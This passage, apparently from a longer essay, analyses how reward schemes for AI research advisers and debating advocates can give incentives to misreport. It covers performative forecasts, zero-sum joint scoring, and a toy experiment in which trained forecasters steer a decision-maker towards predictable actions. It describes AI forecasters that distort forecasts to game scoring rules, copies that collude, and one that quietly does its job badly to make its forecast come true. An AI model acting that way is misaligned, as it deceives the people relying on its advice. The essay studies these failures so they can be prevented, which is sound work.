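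If the system assigned to A is rewarded for the whole laboratory's results, and it knows that A has the lower success rate, it maximizes its reward by conceding. If it wrongly believes that A is better, it will argue for A as hard as before, because the reward does not correct its mistaken belief.

### The price of shared pay

The total has to count everything the laboratory values, including successes it did not fund. If the total counted only the project the laboratory funded, C would score 0.90 and D 0.70, and the adviser would go back to recommending C. The laboratory must therefore keep track of a direction it rejected, which people elsewhere may be pursuing.

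Hudson (2024) objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* that Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach requires a decision-maker to specify what it values, which is often difficult. But the laboratory does not have to write a complete formula in advance, since it can wait and evaluate the one outcome that occurs. Hudson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker values or its ability to report this honestly. After three years with citation tools, the laboratory's head might care more about the things they do well, and score the total accordingly.

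A shared reward also makes it hard to see what any one advocate contributed. Suppose the average total differs by 0.10 between rounds in which A's advocate wins and rounds in which it loses. Each round's result depends heavily on chance, so even if the results are independent, the laboratory would need about 260 rounds of each kind before the difference was twice its standard error, a common threshold for distinguishing a real difference from chance. If the total also included 20 other directions, each with an even chance of success, the laboratory would need more than 4,000 rounds of each kind. Under the original outcome reward, six of each kind would be enough to detect that A's advocate gets more reward by winning.

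Finally, nobody has a strong reason to argue the other side. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their analysis to several experts and conclude that, in general, a firm cannot let any of them profit when the project fails, for example by betting against its shares. The laboratory therefore could not pay A's advocate for B's failures, even though such payments would give the advocate an excellent reason to look for problems with B. A proper rule also cannot pay experts extra for changing the firm's mind. An expert whose information turns out to be useless still expects to earn something. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying experts according to how valuable their information seemed likely to be before they revealed it.

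The loss of opposition matters because opponents do research. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises an argument by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. Organisations often cannot verify what information an agent found, so they pay according to the resulting decision. A single agent asked to look for both the advantages and the disadvantages of a policy then has little reason to find both, because they cancel out and the decision is the same as if the agent had found nothing. If one agent looks for advantages and another looks for disadvantages, each has a reason to keep looking.

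The A/B example shows roughly how much incentive is lost. Suppose the judge is evenly divided, and one advocate could find evidence that would settle the matter in its favour. Under a verdict reward, this evidence is worth 0.50 to either advocate. Under total-result pay, it is worth 0.05 to B's advocate, and A's advocate would lose 0.05 by presenting it. The laboratory could raise the 0.05 to 0.50 by issuing ten times as many shares, but this would also multiply the random variation in everyone's pay by ten.

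Beniers and colleagues add that opposition can be cheaper if the agents investigate one after the other. The organisation can then base the second agent's reward on what the first found. If the first found evidence for its side, the organisation pays the second for finding enough to restore the status quo. A laboratory that tried this with AI advocates would have to be careful about the order in which they spoke, because when Carro and colleagues had models debate in turn, the AI judge was strongly biased towards whichever spoke second.

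### Setting a hurdle

Another repair keeps the advocates opposed and requires the laboratory to measure only the direction it funded. The winning advocate receives 1 if its direction succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus a fixed hurdle in either case. The losing advocate receives 0. Suppose the laboratory sets the hurdle at 0.70 because funded directions usually succeed about 70% of the time. A's advocate expects 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 if it wins, so it does better by losing, while B's advocate expects 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 and still does better by winning.

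The hurdle has to lie between 0.60 and 0.80. If it is lower, both advocates want to win, and if it is higher, neither does. The laboratory therefore needs a fairly good idea of what its best direction could achieve before it hears the arguments. Its own records may not help much. A laboratory that had always funded A would have seen a 60% success rate. If it set the hurdle at 0.60, A's advocate would break even, and if a short run of bad luck had lowered the recorded rate, a hurdle set at that rate would let A's advocate profit.

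A hurdle also doesn't help with C and D. If it is 0.80, C's advocate expects to gain 0.10 by winning and D's advocate expects to lose 0.10, so D's advocate concedes. But D deserves the money, because it would do so badly without it. Any hurdle between 0.70 and 0.90 has this effect, since hurdles favour the direction that does best with funding. A hurdle is safe only when the direction with the higher funded success rate also has the larger resource effect.

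The laboratory could create the same incentives by paying the winner for success and giving the loser a flat 0.70 as compensation. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Craig Boutilier, 2011) uses compensation to solve a related problem, in which an expert has a personal interest in a decision and may misreport a forecast to influence it. Compensating the expert for what it loses when the decision goes the other way removes that temptation. But as Chen and colleagues point out, the decision in Boutilier's model does not affect the event that the expert forecasts. In the laboratory, the decision changes the success rates, so the compensation that would make each advocate indifferent is its direction's resource effect, which the laboratory does not know.

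### Paying for the difference the money made

If the laboratory knew the resource effects, it could reward the adviser for them directly. The adviser would then expect a reward of 0.60 for recommending D and only 0.05 for recommending C. It would also choose correctly between A and B, expecting 0.60 for B and 0.50 for A. However, the laboratory cannot observe the counterfactual outcome.

For assigned advocates, this repair would change nothing even if the laboratory had perfect information. Winning would still be worth 0.50 to A's advocate and 0.60 to B's, as under the plain outcome reward. To make A's advocate concede, the laboratory would also have to deduct what the same money would have achieved for B. A's advocate would then receive 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 for winning.

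Researchers who train teams of AI agents use a similar deduction, called a difference reward. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains that it is hard to determine each agent's contribution when they all share a reward. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action instead. To calculate it, researchers need either the complete formula for the reward or a simulator they can reset and rerun. The choice of default action can also cause problems.

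In the A/B example, the credit A's advocate deserves depends on the default, meaning what would have happened if the advocate had lost. If nobody would have received the money, the total would have been 0.30 instead of 0.80, and the advocate deserves credit for 0.50. If B would have received it, the total would have been 0.90, and the advocate deserves a penalty of 0.10. Only the second calculation is useful for a laboratory that will certainly spend its budget on one of the two.

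Even when researchers can rerun the process, the answer may be misleading. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes several regional AI agents that send their findings to another agent, which writes the medical report. To measure one regional agent's contribution, the researchers removed its findings, had the report rewritten and recorded how much the score fell. The paper notes that the fall also depends on how well the writing agent handles an unfamiliar gap in its information. A judge who tried to decide again without hearing A's advocate would have the same problem, and the laboratory would need another three years to see how the new decision turned out.

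The advocates could supply the missing numbers by bidding for the decision. Suppose each receives the ordinary outcome reward, the judge funds the highest bidder's direction, and the laboratory deducts the losing bid from the winner's reward. A's advocate should bid 0.50 and B's should bid 0.60, since that is what winning is worth to them, so B would be funded. With C and D, the bids would be 0.05 and 0.60, and D would be funded. If A's advocate overestimated A and outbid B's, it would have 0.60 deducted from a reward worth 0.50, and its loss of 0.10 would equal the laboratory's loss from funding A instead of B.

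Economists call this a second-price auction. It works in both examples without the laboratory having to know any of the success rates, but each advocate needs a good estimate of how its own direction would do with and without the money. The laboratory held the debate because nobody was sure of this. If B's advocate underestimated B and bid 0.40, A would get the money and the results would not reveal the mistake.

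### When endorsement inflates the measure

All these repairs assume that the laboratory measures success correctly. But endorsement can also inflate the measure. Suppose it adds *a* to the measured total when the laboratory funds A, and *b* when it funds B. A's advocate then expects a reward of 0.80 + *a* if it wins under total-result pay, and 0.90 + *b* if it loses. It does better by winning whenever

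*a* − *b* > 0.10.

Equal inflation does no harm when advocates are rewarded for the total result, because it cancels out, but it can still make a hurdle ineffective. If endorsement adds 0.15 to whichever direction wins, A's advocate expects 0.75 from a win and clears the hurdle of 0.70, unless the laboratory has raised the hurdle by the same amount.

Inflation is also unlikely to be equal, even if reviewers treat both directions the same way. Suppose the laboratory's endorsement of a direction impresses reviewers so much that they count some fraction of its failures as successes. With funding, A fails 40% of the time and B fails 20% of the time, so A has twice as many failures to excuse. If reviewers excuse 60% of failures, A's score rises by 0.24 and B's by 0.12. This 0.12 difference is enough to make A look like the better choice. The ranking reverses once reviewers excuse more than half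 of the failures.

Some measures can be inflated even more. Tong and colleagues, who trained models to predict and propose highly cited papers, define a paper's potential impact as its expected total number of citations, so citations it attracts because a famous laboratory endorsed it count as impact. They match papers by field and date, but this does not remove the effect, because matched papers can still have had very different amounts of support. If A produces software that many people cite and B produces methods that people use without citing, *a* could easily exceed *b* by more than 0.10.

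Raising the reward does not help if the advocate can influence its own evaluation. Della Penna's *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) studies how an institution can let advice influence its decisions without letting advisers influence their own evaluations. Honest advice is safe if the adviser's gain from honesty exceeds its outside interest in the decision plus an allowance for "leakage", the influence of its report on the evaluation that determines its pay. Suppose A's advocate earns 0.10 more under total-result pay when B wins, but has an outside interest in A worth 0.30. Multiplying its pay by ten raises the 0.10 to 1.00, which outweighs the outside interest. But if the advocate can also persuade the evaluators to add 0.15 to the total whenever A wins, the same increase raises that gain to 1.50, which exceeds the 1.00.

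Della Penna therefore recommends basing each adviser's reward on evidence that its own report cannot influence, such as hidden tests or later audits. This would stop A's advocate from writing the criteria by which the laboratory later judges A. It might not stop the inflation that comes from endorsement, because the proposal deliberately allows a report to affect the evaluation through the laboratory's decision. A reviewer who had never read the advocate's argument could still rate A too generously because the laboratory had chosen it.

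## Rewarding advisers for accurate forecasts

The laboratory could reward an adviser for accurate forecasts rather than for success. A correct warning that a direction will fail would then earn the same reward as a correct prediction that one will succeed, so the adviser would seem to have no reason to favour either. A common measure of accuracy is the squared-error score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It suits weather forecasting because a forecast does not change the weather.

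Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If the true chance is q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures inaccuracy and is zero only when p equals q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, from zero for a certainty to 0.25 for a coin toss. The forecast cannot change the second term, so the forecaster minimizes the expected loss by honestly reporting q. If q is 0.70, for example, the forecaster expects to lose 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

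A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The log score, which is strictly proper, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use the same formula to train language models to predict text.

### When money follows the forecast

Forecasts about research can change what they predict. In the earlier example, the laboratory gives a direction the share of full funding that matches its forecast, so a forecast of p for B leads to a success rate of 0.20 + 0.60p. The adviser's expected Brier loss for B is then

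0.20 + 0.20p − 0.20p².

The honest forecast is the fixed point, 0.50, which allows for its own influence. It also has the highest expected loss of any forecast the adviser could give, 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both wrong by 20 percentage points, but their expected loss is only 0.20 because they push B's success rate to 20% and 80% respectively, which are easier to predict than 50%.

For A, whose success rate is 0.10 + 0.50p, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.30p. This rises with the forecast p, so the adviser does best by forecasting a 0% chance of success. A then gets no money and succeeds 10% of the time. The honest forecast of 0.20 would have given the adviser an expected loss of 0.16 instead of 0.10.

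An adviser asked about both directions will therefore say 0 for A and either 0 or 1 for B. If it says 1 for B, the laboratory correctly puts its whole budget into B and expects 0.90 successes. If it says 0, the laboratory funds nothing and expects 0.30 successes. The adviser's expected loss is the same in both cases.

B's tie is a coincidence. If full funding adds more than 0.50 to a direction's chance of success, the best-paid forecast is always 0 or 1. It is 1 only if the funded and unfunded success rates add up to more than 1. The table applies the same calculation to C and D, the two directions that an adviser paid for success got wrong.

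| Direction | Resource effect | Honest forecast | Best-paid forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 or 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |

The adviser is almost honest about C, which hardly needs the money, and writes off D, which needs it badly.

### Would a different formula help?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. For any such rule, there is a case in which only one forecast is honest and some other forecast scores higher. They also show that if the forecast influences the outcome in a smooth but otherwise random way, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never scores highest.

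A small change to the forecast for A shows why. If the adviser lowers it from 20% to 19%, A's success rate falls to 19.5%. The adviser loses 0.000025 for being off by half a percentage point, but gains more than 100 times as much, 0.003, because A has become more predictable. The penalty for a small lie depends on the square of the error, while the gain is roughly proportional to the size of the lie, so a small enough lie nearly always benefits the adviser.

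Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, with two outcomes and the Brier score, the error in the best-scoring forecast is at most the slope of f times the forecast's distance from 50%. If each extra point in the forecast raises the success rate by 0.2 points, the error cannot exceed 10 points. In their simulations, errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5, where the limit is 25 points. Errors shrank at steeper slopes because the outcome then followed the forecast more closely. Errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common.

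For questions with two outcomes, another formula can make the error as small as the laboratory likes if the slope of f has a known limit. Its stakes rise exponentially along the scale from 0 to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a laboratory using it could end up paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI system trained with this formula might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. The researchers prove that any rule with the same accuracy must have very uneven stakes.

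The adviser would still prefer some accurate forecasts to others. In the S-shaped example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. An adviser rewarded by the exponential formula would choose about 90%. If the laboratory reversed the formula so that the stakes rose as the forecast approached zero, the adviser would choose about 10%. Whoever designed the formula would therefore decide the direction's future, perhaps without realising it.

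With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has a small influence, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. This matters for research, which seldom has just two possible results. For example, a laboratory may distinguish between a working system, a useful dataset and nothing.

### Separate forecasts for each choice

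The laboratory could instead ask the adviser for conditional forecasts of how each direction would do if funded. The correct answers to these do not depend on what the adviser announces. The laboratory could then fund the direction with the better forecast and score that forecast against how the direction turned out.

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that rewarding a single adviser for accurate forecasts cannot guarantee honesty. Their result covers symmetric scoring rules, which measure accuracy without regard to which outcomes anyone wants. Hudson recounts their example, in which one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. An honest adviser gets the first option funded and has an expected log score of −0.69. If the adviser instead reports a 20% chance for the first option and the true 25% for the second, the judge funds the second and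 the adviser's expected score rises to −0.56.

The second option fails three times out of four, so its outcome is easier to predict than a coin toss. The lie has halved the laboratory's chance of success, but the records will show only an accurate forecast of 25%. The Brier score gives the adviser the same incentive, because the expected loss is 0.25 for honesty and 0.19 for the lie.

An adviser rewarded this way has a reason to steer the judge away from bold research. Suppose a bold project has a 30% chance of a result worth 10, and a safe one has a 95% chance of a result worth 1. The bold project is worth 3 on average and the safe one 0.95. But an honest adviser expects a Brier loss of 0.21 if the judge funds the bold project and only about 0.05 if the judge funds the safe one. If the adviser instead puts the bold project's chance at 5%, the project looks worth only 0.50, and the judge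 funds the safe one.

The adviser prefers predictable projects, which aren't always the cautious ones. It would like a project with a 2% chance of success even better, if it could make all the alternatives look worse. A judge would probably notice an adviser who called every proposal hopeless, but pessimism about one ambitious project is often justified and would attract less suspicion. Sometimes the incentive favors honesty. B's 80% chance of success with funding is easier to predict than A's 60%, so an adviser comparing those two has no reason to lie.

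Boeken and colleagues prove that some ways of choosing which direction to fund give the adviser a reason to lie even about the direction that gets funded. Suppose the head will fund a safe direction only if the adviser forecasts at least a 90% chance of success, and will otherwise fund a direction with an even chance. The safe direction's true chance is 85%. If the adviser reports 85%, the head funds the other direction, and the adviser expects to lose 0.25 with an accurate forecast of 50%. If it reports 90%, the head funds the safe direction and the adviser expects to lose only 0.13.

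They suggest rewarding the adviser mainly for the value of the result, as Oesterheld and Conitzer's shares do, and adding a bonus for accuracy that is smaller than the difference in value between any two choices. Funding B yields 0.10 more expected successes than funding A, so a bonus of at most 0.09 could not make it worthwhile to recommend A, but it would still give the adviser a reason to state B's chance of success accurately. The laboratory would need to know roughly how far apart its options were in value, and the bonus would have to be tiny for closely matched directions.

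Boeken and colleagues also propose penalizing the adviser for inaccuracy but not for unpredictability, which for the Brier score means removing the term q(1 − q). The laboratory does not know q, but it can estimate the inaccuracy from repeated results, and the estimate only has to be right on average. This could work for a funder with hundreds of small, similar projects. But the formula needs at least two results from each choice, and the laboratory's head will have only one result after three years. A judge could also occasionally choose at random, so that any forecast might be tested, but would then sometimes have to fund a direction that looked worse.

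### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson gets rid of the unpredictability term without having to estimate it. The method uses two or more forecasters, each of whom says how every direction would do with funding. The judge funds one direction, and each forecaster receives its own accuracy score for that direction minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, y) − the average of s(pⱼ, y) over the other forecasters.

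Here y is the result, pᵢ is forecaster i's prediction for the funded direction, and s is a strictly proper score that treats all outcomes alike. The forecasters' scores always add up to zero. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the first one's expected score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q) cancels because both forecasters face the same uncertainty. A forecaster that steered the judge towards an easy prediction would help its rival just as much as itself.

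Hudson's judge believes the more favourable forecast for each direction, then funds the direction that looks best. The main theorem concerns equilibria, sets of forecasts in which no forecaster could do better by changing only its own. If all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the judge funds the best direction and every forecaster is honest about that direction. Honest forecasts for all the directions always form an equilibrium.

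The proof starts from the fact that every forecaster's expected score in equilibrium is zero. With two forecasters, this is because either could guarantee a score of zero by copying the other, so neither will accept less. Since their scores add up to zero, neither can expect more.

Suppose one forecaster claims that the weaker of Othman and Sandholm's two options has a 60% chance instead of 25%, and the judge believes the claim and funds that option. The other forecaster can say 25% without changing the decision and expects to gain 0.12 when the results arrive. Since that is more than zero, the exaggeration cannot be part of an equilibrium. Understating the stronger option's chance does not work either. If one forecaster says 20%, the other can say 50%, the judge will believe the higher figure and fund the option, and the honest forecaster expects to gain 0.09.

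If the judge believed the lower forecast instead, a single false forecast of 20% would keep the stronger option from being funded, and the lie would go untested as before. Hudson shows that the judge can also believe one forecaster at random or, given fairly standard preferences, average the forecasts of two. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail because they may all give the best direction falsely low forecasts, and no single forecaster could then raise the average enough to get it chosen.

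The method can handle long lists of directions, since a judge could find the best of 64 in six comparisons by repeatedly splitting the list in half and keeping the better half. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can provide this incentive for honesty, so a laboratory is unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

### What the forecasters have to know

The theorem's guarantee is weaker for directions that the judge does not fund. Suppose both forecasters know that A would succeed 60% of the time with funding and B 80%. They will be honest about B, but under the Brier score either can give A any forecast between about 40% and 80% without losing anything. A forecast outside that range is risky because the rival can exploit it. If one forecaster gives A 30%, the other can give it 81%, get A funded, and still be closer to the truth.

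This threat discourages wild forecasts when both forecasters know the truth. If they have different information, it can lead the laboratory to the wrong decision. Suppose the second forecaster honestly but mistakenly forecasts that A would succeed 30% of the time. The first forecaster can then claim 81% for A and expect to gain about 0.05 from the second forecaster's mistake. The laboratory then funds A, although both forecasters know that B is better.

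Hudson hopes later work will relax the assumption of shared information, and considers it less worrying when both forecasters are instances of the same AI model. But two instances are also likely to share their mistakes. If both overestimate A, both will score zero, and the laboratory will fund A without learning anything about B.

Forecasters that care about anything besides their scores might also collude. Two forecasters that both wanted A to win could agree to give A 90% and B 50%, and each would score zero, as if both had been honest. Rivals that cared only about their scores would not keep to this agreement, because either could score higher by telling the truth about A. Two copies of one AI system that both wanted A to win might collude without communicating.

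A reader of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a LessWrong post, asked whether competing forecasters would try to make the world harder to predict. The reply was that this would hurt them all equally, so none would gain an advantage. But according to the same discussion, forecasters that can do more than forecast could still gain by changing the world. For example, an AI system working on B could forecast that B will fail and then quietly do its job badly, beating a rival that did not expect this.

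### Why an ordinary debate is different

AI debate is also zero-sum, but the debaters compete to win the verdict, so each has an incentive to influence which direction is funded. Hudson's forecasters compete to forecast the funded direction's results more accurately, and if they know the same things, neither benefits from one direction being funded over another.

Making the advocates' outcome rewards zero-sum would not give a debate this property. Suppose each advocate gains 1 if its direction succeeds and loses 1 if the other does. A's advocate then expects 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 if A gets the money and 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70 if B does, so winning is worth 1.10. B's advocate expects 0.70 if it wins and −0.40 if it loses, so winning is also worth 1.10. The zero-sum version therefore removes the slight advantage of the plain outcome reward, under which B's advocate had more to gain than A's.

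To use Hudson's method, the laboratory would have to stop assigning sides and ask both systems to forecast both directions. It might lose some useful arguments, because a forecaster who finds a flaw in B's plan can gain by keeping quiet, whereas a debater would want the judge to hear about it. Suppose the flaw reduces B's chance of success to 20%, and the rival, unaware of it, still says 80%. If the judge believes the higher figure and funds B, the forecaster who said 20% expects to gain 0.36. Hudson acknowledges that a judge faced with conflicting forecasts may be unwilling to disregard half of them.

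### Advisers who care about the decision

An adviser may also have a personal interest in what the judge decides. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park or in a banquet hall, depending on the forecast. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall and so has a reason to predict rain.

Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule that pays the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus their personal gain from the decision. If hiring the hall is worth $100 to the forecaster, the mayor deducts $100 whenever she hires it. The gain and the deduction cancel out, leaving only the score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such a forecaster has this form. However, the mayor must know how much the forecaster stands to gain. If she can only narrow each possible gain to a range $20 wide,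 the forecaster can make at most $40 by lying.

Cowgill (2026) examines cases where only the expert knows her stake in the decision, in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*. In the paper's running example, a division manager forecasts demand for a product, and her company uses the forecast to decide whether to expand production. Expansion may bring her a larger budget and more staff. Two managers with the same forecast but different stakes would need different deductions, and a company that asks only for the forecast cannot tell them apart.

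Cowgill proves that if managers with at least two different stakes could hold any of the possible beliefs about demand, the company can guarantee honest forecasts only if it ignores those forecasts when it decides. This is true however small the difference between the stakes. The company can do better by also asking managers about their stakes, but it may have to pay more to get honest answers to both questions.

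Cowgill's company, like Boutilier's mayor, eventually sees the event whatever it decides. The laboratory's head does not, and so cannot simply adopt either solution.

The timing of payment can create a bias too. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that payment schemes that would otherwise reward honesty stop doing so when forecasters prefer to be paid sooner and their forecasts are evaluated only when the event occurs. Someone forecasting a volcanic eruption, for example, has a reason to overstate the chance of an early one. An adviser paid on the day the citation tools first worked would have a reason to predict early success, and that prediction would also help the tools win funding. The laboratory could avoid this bias by scoring the forecast on a date set in advance, whether or not the tools had worked by then.

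## Whether training would teach an AI to exploit the loop

Under the Brier score, an adviser does best by forecasting a 0% chance of success for direction A, although the honest forecast is 20%. But an AI system will give the 0% forecast only if training, or some other process that shapes the system, finds that it scores better.

### Past decisions and decisions the adviser shaped

Suppose a developer trains an adviser on projects that laboratories finished before the adviser existed. Its forecasts cannot change how those projects turned out, so it can improve its score only by being more accurate. If 20% of projects like A succeeded, the adviser learns to forecast a 20% chance of success.

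Suppose the laboratory funds A in line with the adviser's forecasts, and the developer continues training on the results. Most training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) would change the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. This calculation can leave out the forecast's influence on the result, using an instruction called a stop gradient. Training then moves the forecast towards A's latest success rate, which changes in response, until both settle at the fixed point of 20%. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, discusses this kind of training.

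If the calculation includes that influence, each percentage point taken off the forecast lowers A's expected loss by 0.003, so training pushes the forecast to 0% instead. A developer would rarely have a formula for how a laboratory responds to advice, but reinforcement learning works without one. It tries different outputs and reinforces those that score well, whether through accuracy or influence.

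Research provides this kind of feedback slowly. A forecast of 10% for A scores better than one of 20%, but a developer would need about 620 finished projects at each forecast for the difference in scores to reach twice its standard error. A laboratory with three-year projects will never have that many. A large funding agency might, and automated experiments that finish in hours could provide the results much sooner.

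Training that gives the adviser no credit for its influence can still do harm. With the S-shaped function, training would settle on a forecast of 10% or 90%, depending on where it started. An adviser can therefore entrench a mistake without having learned to exploit the loop. It will learn to seek influence only if training credits it for that influence, directly or indirectly.

### Four routes to influence-seeking advice

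Hudson asks how this could happen if nobody deliberately trains a model on its effects on the world, and identifies four routes.

One is that the model searches by considering several possible forecasts, estimating the score that would follow each, and giving the one with the best estimated score. Developers may build this procedure in, or the model may learn it. A research adviser could draft ten assessments of A, predict how the laboratory's head would respond to each, and submit the one most likely to lead to a good score. It could do this even if it had been trained only on old projects, as long as it aimed for a good score and could predict the head's behaviour.

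Selection among models can have the same effect without any model learning to seek influence. In population-based training, developers train many versions of a model at once, discard those that score badly and copy those that score well. *Hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, had raised this problem by 2020, and Hudson cites it on this point. Auto-induced distributional shift means changes that a learning system causes in its own data. An incentive to cause these changes can stay hidden during ordinary training and take effect once developers start choosing between models.

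Selection can also come from customers. In the earlier example, a bold project has a 30% chance of a result worth 10, and a safe one has a 95% chance of a result worth 1. Suppose two companies train advisers only on old projects. One adviser is accurate, so its customers fund bold projects. The other honestly but mistakenly gives bold projects a 5% chance of success, so its customers fund safe ones. After ten projects each, there is about a 95% chance that the mistaken adviser has the better Brier score, because safe projects are easier to predict. Laboratories that choose advisers by their forecasting records will then buy the one that gives worse advice.

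Hudson's third route is generalisation. On an archive of old projects, a model that optimises for accuracy behaves identically to one that optimises for a good score, so the training data would not show the developer which one they had. The two may behave differently once the model is in use and can detect that people will act on its forecasts. This is possible in principle for a research adviser, but Hudson's experiment does not test whether a model trained only on history would change its behaviour in this way.

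Finally, developers may use some method other than gradient-based updating. Hudson says little about this route, but it is easy to imagine for research advice. An adviser might keep notes on which recommendations had scored well and consult them before making the next one. If the notes showed that pessimism about ambitious projects had led to good scores, the adviser could become more pessimistic without any change to its parameters.

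Selection by customers seems the most likely of these to go unnoticed. It does not require a sophisticated model, and a laboratory that hires the adviser with the best record would think it was being careful.

### A toy experiment

Hudson also tested what happens when training does include the forecast's influence on the decision. The simulated world had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to choose an action if the forecast for that action looked good. Hudson trained models to forecast the outcome of each action, and included the forecasts' effect on the decision when computing the gradient.

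Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the actions the decision-maker chose. But average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. As it fell, the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The models had steered the decision-maker towards actions that were easy to predict.

The problem reinforced itself because the less accurate a model's forecast for an action was, the lower its score would be if the decision-maker chose that action, so training pushed it harder to make the action look bad. Training also discouraged corrections that would have made the decision-maker more likely to choose the action. Models trained under Hudson's zero-sum scoring, which compares forecasters with each other, did not develop this behaviour, and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

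In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. Removing the influence from the gradient, which is equivalent to training on historical data, reduced the steering. Scoring a model against an identical copy of itself worked about equally well, because the two methods produce nearly identical gradients. Scoring it against a slightly different version of itself worked faster and gave the decision-maker better results. Hudson suspects this was because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions.

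The experiment shows that gradient descent readily finds the incentive when the developer supplies a gradient that leads to it. The result also held when Hudson changed the scoring rule or first trained the models on historical data. But the experiment provides little evidence about how often the four routes would produce the same behaviour by accident, and a world with eight actions is much simpler than a research field.

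### Systems trained on citations

Existing systems for judging research learn mostly from the past. Tong and colleagues trained their citation judges on papers published up to the end of 2024, then tested them on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. Their best judge, with 30 billion parameters, identified the more cited paper in 83.1% of pairs, up from 71.7% before training. The test was easier than many funding decisions, because one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other.

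The team used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters and a score of 80.9% on the 2025 papers, to train an idea generator. The generator read a highly cited paper and proposed several follow-up projects. The judge compared every proposal with every other, and each proposal's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models then compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the untrained generator. The larger of two trained generators won 81.5% of the time by majority vote.

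Citations explain only part of this improvement. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the generator still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the gain apparently came from training the generator to score well with a language model judge, and the citation data added another 8.5 percentage points.

Kale and colleagues reported in September 2026 that training raised the share of ideas judged impactful from 30.66% to 51.66%. That result also rests on majority votes of three language models, whose individual ratings differed widely. By one model's ratings, the share rose from 3.45% to 19.90%, and by another's it rose from 52.60% to 81.80%. It also rose by the third model's ratings.

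Neither team carried out the ideas as research, and a sample printed by Kale and colleagues shows why this matters. Their trained generator proposed a system for detecting attempts to fool facial recognition and wrote that its method would "achieve state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", though nobody had built or tested the system. The researchers had tried to keep results out of the training descriptions, but the generator still wrote as if reporting a success, and the evaluation counted the idea as impactful.

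### What the controls leave open

A judge could predict citations by recognising what famous researchers work on. Tong and colleagues tested for this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter. They also used 245 pairs of papers with very similar titles and abstracts. Training improved the accuracy of their two main judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these sets, so the judges had learned more than which professors, institutions or broad topics attract citations.

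These controls don't equalise support. A professor may put five students on one project and none on another, and two papers on the same topic may have had very different computing budgets or publicity. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot remove every bias from citations. In a sample of its reasoning, the best judge's considerations included "citation momentum" and "broader research dynamics", which sound more like popularity than merit.

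The judges' performance on other measures is similarly ambiguous. After training only on citations, the best judge also got better at predicting which of two conference submissions had received higher scores from reviewers. Its accuracy rose by about 12 points to 88.5%, which suggests that it had learned something about quality, at least as reviewers see it. But it also improved by 8 points at predicting which papers attracted more online attention.

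Kale and colleagues adjusted for a paper's age and research goal, but not for its authors or institution. During training, they compared each generated idea only with others for the same goal, so an idea could not gain an advantage from a fashionable goal, though it could still gain one from a fashionable method.

Trehan and Chopra object to citation measures altogether, partly because prestige influences citations and partly because citations arrive so late that a language model may already have learned from its training data which papers did well. Tong and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the objection about timing. On 194 pairs of papers published after the underlying model's release, training still raised the best judge's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. They have no comparable answer to the objection about prestige, because a judge could predict citations accurately by predicting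 the effects of prestige.

Both systems therefore inherit the cumulative advantage in the citation record. If a direction drew citations because a large laboratory had staffed it, the systems will tend to rate similar ideas highly. However, their forecasts do not yet make themselves come true. Tong and colleagues scored the 2025 papers retrospectively, so the judge's forecasts could not have caused the citations that proved them right.

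### What would close the loop

Three further steps would make such a system self-fulfilling:

1. Funders, readers or other AI systems use its scores to choose what to support or read.
2. The chosen work attracts more citations because of that support or attention.
3. Developers retrain the system on the new citations.

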